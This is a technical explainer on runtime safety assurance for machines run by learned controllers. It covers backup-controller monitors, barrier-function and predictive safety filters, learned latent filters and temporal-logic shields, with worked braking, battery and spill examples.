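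This record is encouraging but incomplete evidence for a machine with a learned policy and no override. An F-16 pilot nearly always pulls up without help, while a learned policy might need rescuing much more often and from more unusual positions. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Auto GCAS is designed not to act during landing, at very low speed or when a part it depends on has failed. The pilot keeps flying in these cases, but an uncrewed machine would need another fallback.

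In test aircraft that fly experimental AI controllers, a person is the backup rather than the main controller. Castrejon describes one such aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Its monitor confines the AI to a restricted range of flight conditions and gives control to a human pilot if the aircraft leaves that range.

### Switching too late

The 31.5-metre switch point is right only if the monitor's measurements of the car's position and speed are exact. If the position can be wrong by 1 metre and the speed by 0.5 m/s, the car may be closer and faster than measured, so the monitor has to switch at 34.3 metres. At 15 m/s, each extra 0.1 seconds of computing time adds another 1.5 metres to this distance.

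Engineers can allow for known errors and delays by widening the margin, which leaves the policy less room to work. They can also check more often. Checking every 0.01 seconds would cut the distance travelled between checks from 1.5 metres to 15 centimetres, but it needs a faster computer or a simpler check. A simpler check is often more cautious, so it may need a larger margin, which would offset some of the gain.

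A backup controller doesn't help if the monitor fails to detect the danger. The Cruise taxi, for instance, sent its braking command too late to avoid the pedestrian. Engineers have to measure the delay from the first sign of danger until the brakes act, including the time the sensors and software take to detect an object.

### Switching when nothing is wrong

A drone that runs a check every 0.1 seconds makes 6,000 checks during a ten-minute lake crossing. If each check has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the crossing is about 6%. With a permanent latch, a single false alarm would end the mission unnecessarily.

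One remedy is to switch only after two failed checks in a row. If false alarms were independent, the chance of two consecutive ones during the crossing would be less than one in a million. But a sensor glitch often lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so the improvement would be smaller. The machine also has to remain recoverable for one more interval, which moves the car's switch point from 31.5 to 33 metres.

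Engineers can also give the machine more than one way to recover. A car that can either brake or swerve can recover in more situations than one that can only brake, so the monitor can leave the policy in control for longer. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft collision-avoidance system that considers nine manoeuvres. With several manoeuvres available, the monitor can wait until only one still works and then use it. This minimises interruptions but leaves no alternative if that manoeuvre fails.

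Backups can also conflict with each other. An aircraft may have one that avoids the ground and another that keeps it out of a no-fly zone. If the switch activates the ground-avoidance backup first, the aircraft may enter the zone. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop and takes longer. On a crewless machine, the engineers have to decide which backup takes priority before the run.

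### A backup that uses the same faulty sensor

Suppose the car's distance sensor reads 10 metres too far, and the policy and the monitor both use it. The monitor switches when the reading is 31.5 metres, but the obstacle is only 21.5 metres away. The car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the brakes and the switch work perfectly. The proof of the switching rule is still correct, but it assumes that the monitor has the car's true state.

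One failed unit can disable a lot of equipment at once. In December 2023, an F-16C crashed near Kunsan Air Base in South Korea after its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather. The pilot lost the primary flight and navigation instruments, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. A backup controller that relied on that unit for its readings would have lost them at the same time.

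The usual remedy is to give the monitor and the backup a separate sensor, preferably of a different type. Two identical cameras can both fail in fog, while a radar would probably keep working. The extra sensor adds weight, cost and power use, and engineers have to decide what happens when the two sensors disagree. Acting on the shorter distance is safer for the car but causes more needless stops. With three sensors, the monitor can take the middle reading, which is reliable as long as only one sensor is wrong.

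Simple software checks catch some faults with fewer resources. Hobbs and colleagues mention rejecting values outside a plausible range and watching for parts that stop sending signals. Auto GCAS needs such checks because a bad navigation reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. But a reading that is wrong by 10 metres may still fall within the plausible range.

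Engineers can also choose a backup that needs fewer sensors. A drone without a position reading could descend slowly using only its gyroscopes to stay level and its altimeter to judge height. It would drift with the wind, so this works over an open field but not over a lake or a crowd.

### A backup built for different conditions

The backup can also fail because conditions have changed. On the slippery road, where the car needs 52.5 metres to stop, a monitor still set for good grip will switch to the backup 31.5 metres from the obstacle, and the car will hit it at about 10 m/s. This is especially dangerous because the unfamiliar conditions that cause errors in a learned policy may also weaken its backup, so both can fail at the same time.

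Engineers can design for the worst road in the operating envelope and switch to the backup at 54 metres. On a dry road, the backup then takes over 22.5 metres earlier than necessary. In city traffic, the car would rarely have 54 metres clear ahead, so the backup would be in control most of the time.

A less restrictive approach is to measure the braking strength during the run, perhaps by braking briefly on an empty stretch, and update the monitor's model. This takes time, and the result may not apply to an icy patch further on. The car also has to finish measuring before it reaches the switch point for the worst road, because after that it may be too late to switch safely if braking turns out to be weak.

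If the machine leaves the recoverable set anyway, the backup should still limit the harm as far as possible. In the slippery-road example, braking still cuts the impact speed by about a third. Engineers should therefore also test the backup from states outside R, to check that it moves the machine back towards safety where it can and does not make an unavoidable collision worse.

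## Correcting unsafe commands with a safety filter

A safety filter is a form of runtime assurance that lets safe commands through unchanged and corrects unsafe ones, usually as little as possible, to keep the machine's state in a safe set. If a slightly gentler version of the policy's command would be safe, a filter can make that small correction, whereas a monitor that switches to a backup controller takes control away from the policy completely.

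*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three main ways to build a safety filter by how they represent the safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the whole set in advance. A control barrier function describes a safe set with a formula. A predictive safety filter checks at each step that the machine still has a safe plan, without ever calculating the set.

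### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Let g(s) be the margin between state s and failure, with negative values inside the failure set F. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, g is the gap in metres. The gap can look comfortable when the car is already going too fast to stop, so engineers calculate a second number, V(s). This is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it always chooses the best command u while the disturbances w, from the allowed set D, always do the most harm. The calculation works backwards from the last of H steps:

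Vₖ(s) = min{ g(s), max over u of [ min over w of Vₖ₊₁(f(s, u, w)) ] }, starting from V_H(s) = g(s).

A program lays a grid over all the states and applies this formula repeatedly to every grid point until the values stop changing. Suppose the car is 1 metre from the obstacle, so its margin is 1 metre, and it is moving at 15 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and the time step is 0.1 seconds. Even with full braking, the car will be almost half a metre past the front of the obstacle one step later, so the first backward pass lowers its value from 1 to about −0.5. Later passes account for more of the car's motion, and the value settles at −21.5 because the car needs 22.5 metres to stop.

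The states where V is at least zero form the largest safe set. During the run, the filter accepts the policy's command if V will be at least zero in the next state under every disturbance in D. Otherwise it applies the command with the highest worst-case V. Apart from small numerical errors, no filter can give the policy more freedom without allowing a failure under some disturbance in D.

This method is hard to scale because the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, the car's gap and speed need 10,000 grid points, six variables need a trillion, and a quadrotor's twelve (its position, orientation and the rates at which both change) would need 10²⁴. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. Once the table has been computed, looking up a value is quick.

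In this basic form, the filter still overrides the policy completely at the edge of the safe set, so control can switch rapidly between the two, as it can between a policy and a backup controller. Filters that use barrier functions avoid this by correcting commands earlier and more gently.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(s) is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast h may fall. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

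minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h), with u within the machine's limits,

where u_π is the policy's command and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When h is large, it may fall quickly. When h reaches zero, it may not fall at all.

For the car, let d be the gap, v the speed, u the commanded acceleration and a = 5 m/s² the hardest braking available, and suppose that the brakes act at once. A suitable barrier is the gap that would remain after a full stop:

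h = d − v²/(2a).

This is also the value V that the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation gives for this car. The gap shrinks by v metres per second and the speed changes by u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. If h may fall no faster than h per second, which means α(h) = h, the condition becomes

u ≤ a(h/v − 1).

At 15 m/s and a gap of 40 metres, h is 40 − 22.5 = 17.5, and the filter caps the command at 5 × (17.5/15 − 1), or about 0.83 m/s². It leaves a policy command of 0.5 m/s² unchanged and reduces a command of 2 m/s² to 0.83. At the same speed and a gap of 30 metres, h is 7.5 and the command must be at most −2.5 m/s², so the car must brake at half strength or more.

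The choice of α determines how early the filter steps in. The table compares two choices at 15 m/s.

| Gap | h | Highest command if α(h) = h | Highest command if α(h) = 2h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 17.5 m | 0.83 m/s² | 6.67 m/s² |
| 37.5 m | 15 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 7.5 m | −2.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 22.5 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) simulate a similar car travelling at 6 m/s under a policy that never brakes. With α(h) = 2h, the barrier filter starts braking 6.6 metres from the obstacle and slows the car smoothly. A filter that switches only at the edge of the safe set does not brake until 3.6 metres, and then brakes as hard as possible.

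While h is zero or positive, the formula never requires more braking than the car can deliver, so h is a valid barrier. The gap alone would not work as a barrier because it shrinks at a rate of v regardless of the command at that instant, so the filter could not help satisfy the condition by changing the command.

If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as acceleration does here, the optimisation is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. As long as h is valid and the model is right, a machine that starts with h ≥ 0 is guaranteed to keep h ≥ 0. This assumes continuous control. For a filter that updates every Δt seconds, Hsu and colleagues require α(h) to be less than h/Δt, so that h cannot fall to zero between updates. With α(h) = h and updates every 0.1 seconds, h falls by at most about a tenth per update.

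As with barrier certificates, finding a valid h for a complicated machine is the hard part. Hand-written barriers usually cover only part of the largest safe set, so the filter blocks some safe commands. A barrier can also leave the machine stuck, which would end the run if nobody could free it. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) reports a simulation in which a standard barrier filter permanently stopped a wheeled robot at the first obstacle, because the filter's condition depended on the robot's forward speed but not on its turning.

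### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans N steps ahead and looks for a sequence of commands that ends in a small set of states, S_f, where a simple controller is known to keep the machine safe:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_π‖² subject to
s₀ = the current state,
sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, uᵢ), with every sᵢ outside F and every uᵢ within the machine's limits,
s_N in S_f.

The filter then applies only the first command, u₀, and plans again at the next step. If a safe plan can begin with the policy's own command, the filter applies that command unchanged.

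If the filter finds no new plan, the machine follows the last safe plan the filter found, as in the Black-Box Simplex design. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the filter keeps searching for a new plan over a shorter horizon while the machine follows the old one, until the machine reaches S_f. If a safe plan exists at the start and the model is exact, the machine therefore always has a safe plan to follow.

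For the car, S_f could be the states where it is standing still. Engineers then don't need to calculate a large safe set, but the filter has to plan far enough ahead for the car to stop. At 15 m/s the car takes 3 seconds to stop, which is 60 steps of 0.05 seconds. Hess and colleagues use 30 steps in their example, so their filter can find a plan only at speeds up to 7.5 m/s. It would treat any faster car as unsafe, even on an empty road.

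The planning takes much more computation than a barrier check. The problem is still a quadratic program when the equations are linear, but it is harder for most real machines, and the solver may take too long or fail.

Some simpler filters simulate one fixed backup manoeuvre instead of searching for a plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that these filters often judge safety by whether the backup manoeuvre is feasible rather than whether the policy could safely continue. The filter may therefore override a policy that is about to steer around an obstacle, because the backup only brakes and could no longer stop in time. A predictive filter that can plan a swerve would let the policy continue.

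| Filter | Work before the run | Work at each step | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi | Calculate V on a grid, for up to about six variables | Look up a value | D includes every real disturbance, and the grid is fine enough |
| Barrier function | Find h and prove it valid | Solve one small optimisation | The model is right, and h allows for the machine's limits |
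| Predictive | Find a small final safe set | Plan over the whole horizon | The model is right, and a safe plan exists at the start |

### When the model is wrong

On the slippery road from the earlier examples, the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s². At 15 m/s it needs 45 metres to stop, so at a gap of 40 metres the true value of h is −5, and a collision is unavoidable. The filter still uses a = 5, calculates h as 17.5 and permits the car to accelerate.

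If the policy holds a steady 15 m/s, the filter first commands gentle braking 37.5 metres from the obstacle. The car hits the obstacle at about 7.9 m/s, whereas full braking from 40 metres would have cut the impact speed to 5 m/s. The problem first becomes visible at about 26 metres, when the filter commands more than 2.5 m/s² and the car doesn't slow as commanded. By then the car needs almost 39 metres to stop.

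The simplest remedy, as with a backup controller, is to design for the worst road. With a = 2.5 in the barrier, the filter starts slowing a car at 15 m/s when the gap is 60 metres instead of 37.5. The highest speed the car may hold at a gap of 40 metres falls from 15.6 to 11.9 m/s, even on a dry road.

Engineers can also put a bound on an outside disturbance. A 5% downhill slope, for example, adds about 0.5 m/s² to the car's acceleration. The barrier must then assume a net braking limit of 4.5 m/s², because the brakes can deliver only 5. If engineers only subtracted 0.5 from the acceleration cap, the filter would require 5.5 m/s² of braking at h = 0. With the corrected barrier, a car travelling at 15 m/s with 40 metres left must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, whereas without the slope it could accelerate at up to 0.83 m/s².

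Hamilton-Jacobi reachability already accounts for the worst disturbance w in D, and a predictive filter can allow for disturbances by keeping its plans further from the limits. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) does this for linear systems. Its backup controller keeps the machine within every limit and returns it to the safe set within N steps, for any sequence of disturbances inside the stated bound.

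*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* deals with errors in a robot's measured position by increasing the safety margin only near the boundary of the safe set. In simulation, this approach scored best among the barrier filters tested on a measure that combined deviation from the task with control effort. In a hardware demonstration, a filter without any such margin let the robot drive off a platform and tip over after 24 seconds.

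The machine can also estimate the uncertain quantity while it runs and keep a margin only for the error in the estimate. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does this for disturbances such as wind. If the car estimated its braking limit as 4 m/s², give or take 0.5, it could use 3.5 m/s² in the barrier and start slowing at 47 metres instead of 60.

*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) compares this approach with a fixed worst-case margin in a 12-second simulation. The mission was impossible with the fixed margin, but the adaptive filter completed it as its estimates approached the true values. The adaptive filter used 38% more control effort because it carried out manoeuvres that the fixed-margin filter did not perform. The proof requires the true values to lie within a range that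 the engineers state beforehand. An overly wide range only makes the filter more cautious at first, but the proof no longer applies if the range is too narrow to include the true values.

Estimation works best when ordinary operation reveals the unknown quantity. A drone can measure the wind's effect throughout a flight, but a car has to brake hard to measure how well it can brake. A machine that gets one run should therefore start with the worst-case margin and reduce it only as measurements come in, even though this slows the early part of the run.

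### Learning the filter from data

A humanoid robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds, far too many for a grid. If it has to avoid spilling a drink, nobody can write a formula for the failure set. Researchers therefore train a neural network to approximate V or h from examples. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), for instance, trains a barrier by reinforcement learning against an adversary that picks the disturbances. The resulting filter needs no explicit equations of motion and no assumptions about the form of the uncertainty.

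Approximating V with a trained network loses the Hamilton-Jacobi guarantee. That guarantee holds because V satisfies its equation at every state, whereas a trained network satisfies it only roughly, and mostly at states like those in its training data. Hsu and colleagues say that filters based on such networks come with no guarantees. Engineers can recover a guarantee by proving before the run that the network's barrier is valid, which so far works only for small systems, or by having a trusted program check each backup plan.

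For robots that rely on cameras, researchers use a world model, a network that compresses images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each command will change it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a classifier to recognise failures from the latent state, then approximated V using the world model's predictions, without further trials on the robot.

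They tested the filter on a robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles. The training data included 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. A deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 lifts both with and without it. With only 15 lifts, though, the 95% confidence interval for the poor policy's spill rate with the filter still reaches about half.

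The same filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a different tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one kind, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the network recognised the new bags as similar objects but could not predict how they would move. This is an awkward weakness in a filter meant for unfamiliar conditions, because objects that look familiar can still move differently.

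World models can also predict impossible escapes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model whose training data had no examples of a car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model was used to predict the result of driving in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside. A filter based on that prediction would classify the manoeuvre as safe.

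One way to handle unfamiliar situations is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid, like a collision. The filter then steers the robot back towards familiar situations. This also keeps the robot out of places that are new but harmless. If conditions change everywhere at once, as when dust covers a landing site, there may be no familiar situation left to steer towards.

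More fundamentally, the latent state may leave out the hazard altogether. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a maze with a randomly placed block that was visible in the camera images. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter that used the world model's latent state gave the same result for both scenes in every pair.

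Mootz and colleagues calibrated this filter to accept about 2% of dangerous pushes, and it accepted 1.8% overall. But it accepted 15.3% of the pushes that were dangerous because of the block. Most of the dangers came from the walls, which never moved, so the high miss rate for the block had little effect on the average. Whoever approves a learned filter should therefore ask for its miss rate on each kind of hazard.

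A separate network trained only to predict safety did much better. It accepted 2.9% of the pushes that the block made dangerous and refused 16% of safe pushes instead of 30%. With this network as the filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, the same share as with no filter. With the filter on the world model's latent state, it reached 39%. These results come from one simulated maze, but they suggest that a filter should not simply reuse the policy's representation of the world.

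### Adjusting a learned filter during the run

Because a learned V contains errors, engineers usually set the filter to intervene at a threshold above zero. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set this threshold before the run. Conformal prediction uses past errors to choose a margin with a stated miss rate. The paper then checks the system again with the new threshold, because changing when the filter intervenes changes which states the machine reaches.

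*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents Adaptive Conformal Filtering, a method that adjusts the filter's threshold during the run. The method predicts a safety value for each command and compares it with an updated value one step later, after the next camera image arrives. It records how much the prediction overestimated safety. The filter subtracts a margin qₜ from each new prediction and switches to a learned safe policy if the result is too low.

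The margin is large enough to cover a share 1 − δₜ of the past errors. With ten past errors and δₜ = 0.2, for example, it equals the ninth smallest. After each step, the filter updates δₜ:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + λ(δ − eₜ),

where δ is the target miss rate and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers δₜ by 0.04, which tends to widen the margin, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01.

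Huriot and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. They trained V for a constant speed and exact steering, then disturbed one or both by up to 100% at every step. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps in runs of about 600 steps.

| Disturbance | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
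| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car reached every goal with each method. Without disturbances, the adaptive filter used the safe policy for 22 steps per run, compared with 10 for the fixed threshold. With both disturbances, the figures were 26 and 18.

In a harder simulation with movable obstacles, the fixed threshold allowed 140 unsafe steps out of 1,000. The adaptive filter allowed 36 with a target miss rate of 0.2 and 20 with a target of 0.1. But both kinds of filter greatly reduced the number of goals reached per run, from 5.9 with no filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 1.2 or 0.8 with the adaptive filter, depending on the target miss rate.

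In these experiments, a step counts as "unsafe" when the learned V is too low. The count therefore misses dangerous states that the network wrongly classifies as safe, and the tables don't report collisions. The experiments show that the filter keeps the machine away from states the network classifies as dangerous, which is weaker evidence of safety than a count of crashes would be.

The guarantee is also weak for a short run. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from δ by at most (max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + λ)/(λT). If δₜ starts at 0.2, this is 17/T. This limits the miss rate to 21.7% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 100, but the formula gives no useful limit for the first 21 steps. The filter can't miss on every early step, because when it has too few past errors to set a margin for δₜ, it switches to the safe policy and records no miss. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and note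 that it doesn't certify the safe policy either. They suggest carrying what the filter has learned from one task to the next, so that early tasks calibrate it for later ones, but a machine with a single short task can't do this.

### A proof about a simple model or a rough fit to a realistic one

With a barrier function, the car will not hit the obstacle if the brakes deliver at least 2.5 m/s² and the measured gap is right. Engineers can examine this claim before the run by testing the brakes on wet and icy roads and debating whether 2.5 m/s² is low enough. A learned filter relies on the run resembling the training data, which is much harder to check in advance.

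But the proof covers only what the model contains. A barrier based on gap and speed cannot prevent a spill, and it will not protect a pedestrian whom the car has failed to detect. Hess and colleagues stress that a filter cannot enforce requirements that nobody can model or measure. They add that proving a safe set for a complicated machine can take as much effort as validating the controller that the filter supervises. A team might put that effort into an obstacle formula even though most of its machine's failures come from misread images.

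When a machine gets only one run, a filter with a proof of safety should take priority wherever a few measurable quantities describe the danger, such as height, speed, battery charge or distance from a wall. A good long-run average is little help if the first miss destroys the machine. A learned filter may be the only option for spills, soft objects and hazards that only a camera can detect, and reducing spills from 11 in 15 to 4 in 15 is a real gain.

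Engineers can use both filters if they run the learned one first and the proven one last. The proof still holds because it applies to any command, including one that the learned filter has made worse. In the reverse order, the learned filter could turn a safe command into an unsafe one with nothing left to correct it. On a delivery drone, the learned filter might steer the drone away from people on the shore, while a barrier function keeps it from descending too fast to stop above the ground. The two can still conflict. If the learned filter commands a dive to avoid someone and the barrier function blocks it, the drone may fly on towards the person, so the team has to test the filters together.

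## Ruling out unsafe decisions with a shield

A safety filter can make a command slightly gentler, but many decisions are choices between separate options, such as whether a rover goes left or right, whether a satellite leaves its observation mode, or whether a delivery drone recharges before its next trip. For these decisions, engineers can use a shield, a component that blocks any option that could lead to a violation of a stated rule. They usually compute the shield before the run, from the rule and a finite model of the machine and its surroundings.

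### Rules about time

Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". For a rover that must never run out of power away from its charger, the rule is

G(charge > 0 or at the charger).

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the example of a hot-water tank whose inflow valve wears out if it switches too often. Once the valve closes, it must stay closed for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the rule is

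G((open and X closed) → (XX closed and XXX closed)).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it is also closed at the two steps after that.

Both are safety properties, which means that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The rover eventually reaches the crater" is not a safety property, because however long the rover has gone without reaching the crater, it could still get there later. A shield can keep the rover out of states from which it can't reach the crater, but it generally leaves the policy to decide whether to go there, and a rover that never leaves its charger still obeys the battery rule.

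### Working backwards from an empty battery

Suppose the rover drives along a straight track with its charger at position 0. At each step it moves one position out or back, which uses one unit of charge. The battery holds six units, and the rover can refill it at the charger. Positions 0 to 6 and charge levels 0 to 6 give 49 states.

A program first marks the six states that break the rule, those with no charge at position 1 or beyond. It then marks every state from which every move leads to a marked state, and repeats this until a pass adds no new states. The first pass adds the states with one unit of charge at position 2 or beyond, and the second adds those with two units at position 3 or beyond. After five passes, the program has marked 21 states. The other 28 form the winning region, in which the charge is at least equal to the distance from the charger.

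The shield permits a move only if it ends in the winning region. An outward move from position x with charge b leaves b − 1 units for a return trip of x + 1 moves, so the shield requires

b − 1 ≥ x + 1.

A rover that sets out with six units passes this test at positions 0, 1 and 2. At position 3 it has three units left, and another outward move would leave two units for a four-move return trip. The shield therefore turns the rover round, and it reaches the charger just as the battery runs out.

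Now suppose that the track slopes down from the charger, so each move back uses two units. The rover still turns round at position 3 with three units. It reaches position 2 with one unit left, sets off again and stops halfway to position 1 with a dead battery. The shield's decisions are correct under its model, in which every move uses one unit. The first sign that the model is wrong comes on the way back, when the rover no longer has enough charge to reach the charger.

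Engineers can allow for such hazards by treating the environment as an opponent. After each move by the rover, the opponent can pick any outcome in the model. The program now marks a state if every available move has at least one outcome that leads to a marked state. Including more outcomes in the model causes the program to mark more states, so the rover has to turn round sooner.

| Cost of a move in the model | Farthest position the shield permits |
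|---|---|
| Always one unit | 3 |
| One unit out, two units back | 2 |
| One or two units in either direction, at the opponent's choice | 1 |

The same calculation accounts for how rules interact. The water tank must stay below 100 litres, its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and a second rule keeps the valve open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to 6 litres may flow in during that time, so the shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a limit that is calculated rather than written into the rules.

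### Before or after the policy chooses

A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Suppose a policy scores three routes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first route is unsafe. With a pre-shield, the policy takes the second route. A simple post-shield may substitute either safe route, including the one the policy scored lowest. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this by having the policy rank its actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

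Pre-shields and post-shields give the same safety guarantee, because both let only safe actions reach the machine. A post-shield is easier to add to a finished policy, because the policy needs no information about the shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, notes that pre-shielding is simple with learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions but can be difficult with others.

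Alshiekh and colleagues first tested shields on a simulated car, the water tank, the video game Seaquest and robots in two small grid worlds. The shields for the car, the tank and the grid worlds each took two seconds or less to compute. The shielded car never crashed during training, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end. Shielded policies also tended to learn faster, although the shield made no difference to the score in Seaquest. Nearly a decade later, most of the evidence still comes from games and simulations, and the 2025 review describes uses in robotics and driving as first steps.

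### What a probability threshold means in one run

A worst-case shield, like the rover's, prevents all violations if its model is right. But it may forbid a drone from entering any street if the model includes gusts that could push the drone into a building. For each action, a probabilistic shield instead calculates how low the machine could keep the risk of a violation over the next h steps after taking that action. It permits the action if this minimum risk is at most a threshold ε.

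The review demonstrates the difference in a simulation where wind has a 5% chance at each step of blowing a delivery drone off course. With ε = 0, the drone learned to fly the long way round a building. With ε at 3% or 5%, it flew through a gap between buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than a drone trained without a shield.

This threshold applies to each decision separately. Suppose a rover can repeatedly take a shortcut that destroys it 1% of the time, and ε is 1%. The shield permits the shortcut every time, because the rover could drive safely afterwards. If the rover takes it 100 times, its chance of being destroyed is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

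*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proves that the risk over n decisions is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the threshold for each decision. The proof assumes that the machine starts in a safe state, always knows its state and never runs out of permitted actions. To guarantee a risk of at most 1% over 100 decisions this way, engineers would need to set ε to about 0.01%.

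A shield can also keep a risk budget for the whole run, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues propose in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the budget is 1% and each shortcut carries a risk of 0.4%, about 0.6% remains after the first shortcut and about 0.2% after the second, so the shield blocks the third.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* criticises an older family of methods because they restrict a machine for risks it has already survived. A machine's third risky shortcut is no more dangerous than its first, but people approve a mission before it starts, and a 1% limit on the risk of the whole mission holds only if the early risks count towards it.

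Even then, 1% means that about one in 100 such missions would fail if the model's probabilities were right. Flying the mission can hardly confirm this, because a single success shows only that the failure rate is below 95%, at 95% confidence, by the zero-failure bound.

A fixed threshold can also leave the machine with no permitted action at all. A relative threshold avoids this by always permitting the safest action, but as Scarbro and colleagues point out, even that action may be entirely unsafe. They suggest that a machine with no permitted action could abort or revert to manual control. A machine that humans cannot override can't revert to manual control, so it has to use its fallback. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a compromise that uses a fixed threshold when at least one action meets it and otherwise takes the safest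 action.

### When the state or the probabilities are uncertain

The rover's shield requires the rover's position and charge as inputs. If a neural network estimates this state incorrectly from camera images, the shield may permit an action that is unsafe in the true state. Scarbro and colleagues have the network output a set of possible states, and use conformal prediction to calibrate the set so that it includes the true state with a chosen probability. The shield then permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set.

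They tested this on a simulated robot that followed the centre line of an airport taxiway, with 15 possible states. Raising the chosen probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But the sets grew, and the robot more often had no permitted action. At 95%, the robot was more likely to complete its run than with a shield that relied only on the network's single best estimate.

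Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also use earlier observations. Their shield keeps a range for the probability of each state, because tests on a limited number of images can't establish the network's exact error rates. Suppose the ground ahead is either firm or loose, and the rover puts the probability of firm ground between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then reports "firm". It does so 70% to 90% of the time on firm ground and 20% to 40% of the time on loose ground. The lowest updated probability of firm ground is

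(0.4 × 0.7)/(0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If driving on is safe only on firm ground, a shield that requires a probability of at least 0.5 permits it, and one that requires 0.6 does not.

In four simulated tasks, this approach was most useful where shields based on exact error rates were too optimistic and a method that ignored probabilities was too restrictive. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version based on sampling could handle larger models but has no guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, so a dust storm that made the camera much less reliable could invalidate it.

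The model's probabilities, such as how often a wheel slips, may also be uncertain. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate a range for each probability from samples and design their shield for the worst value in every range. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. If a wheel never slips in ten moves, the zero-failure upper bound on its probability of slipping is about 26%, which falls to 0.015% after 20,000 moves without a slip. Their ranges are wider than these bounds imply because all of them must contain the true probabilities at once with 95% confidence.

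In simulated tests, shields that used single best estimates often missed the required safety level when they had few or moderately many samples, while shields that used ranges met it. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, however, small samples gave such wide ranges that no shield could reach the required level. Each evaluation had only 15 runs, so the main support for these shields is the proof. The samples also came from the same simulator in which the policies later ran, so the tests don't account for any sim-to-real gap.

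### Models that are too large or leave something out

As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, each new variable multiplies the size of the model. A model of a rover on a grid of 100 by 100 positions with 100 charge levels has a million states. Recording which of ten sites the rover has visited increases that to about a billion.

The simplest remedy is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. The visited sites don't affect the battery rule, so the shield needs only the original million states. The 2025 review reports that current methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes splitting the model into smaller parts and computing a shield for each.

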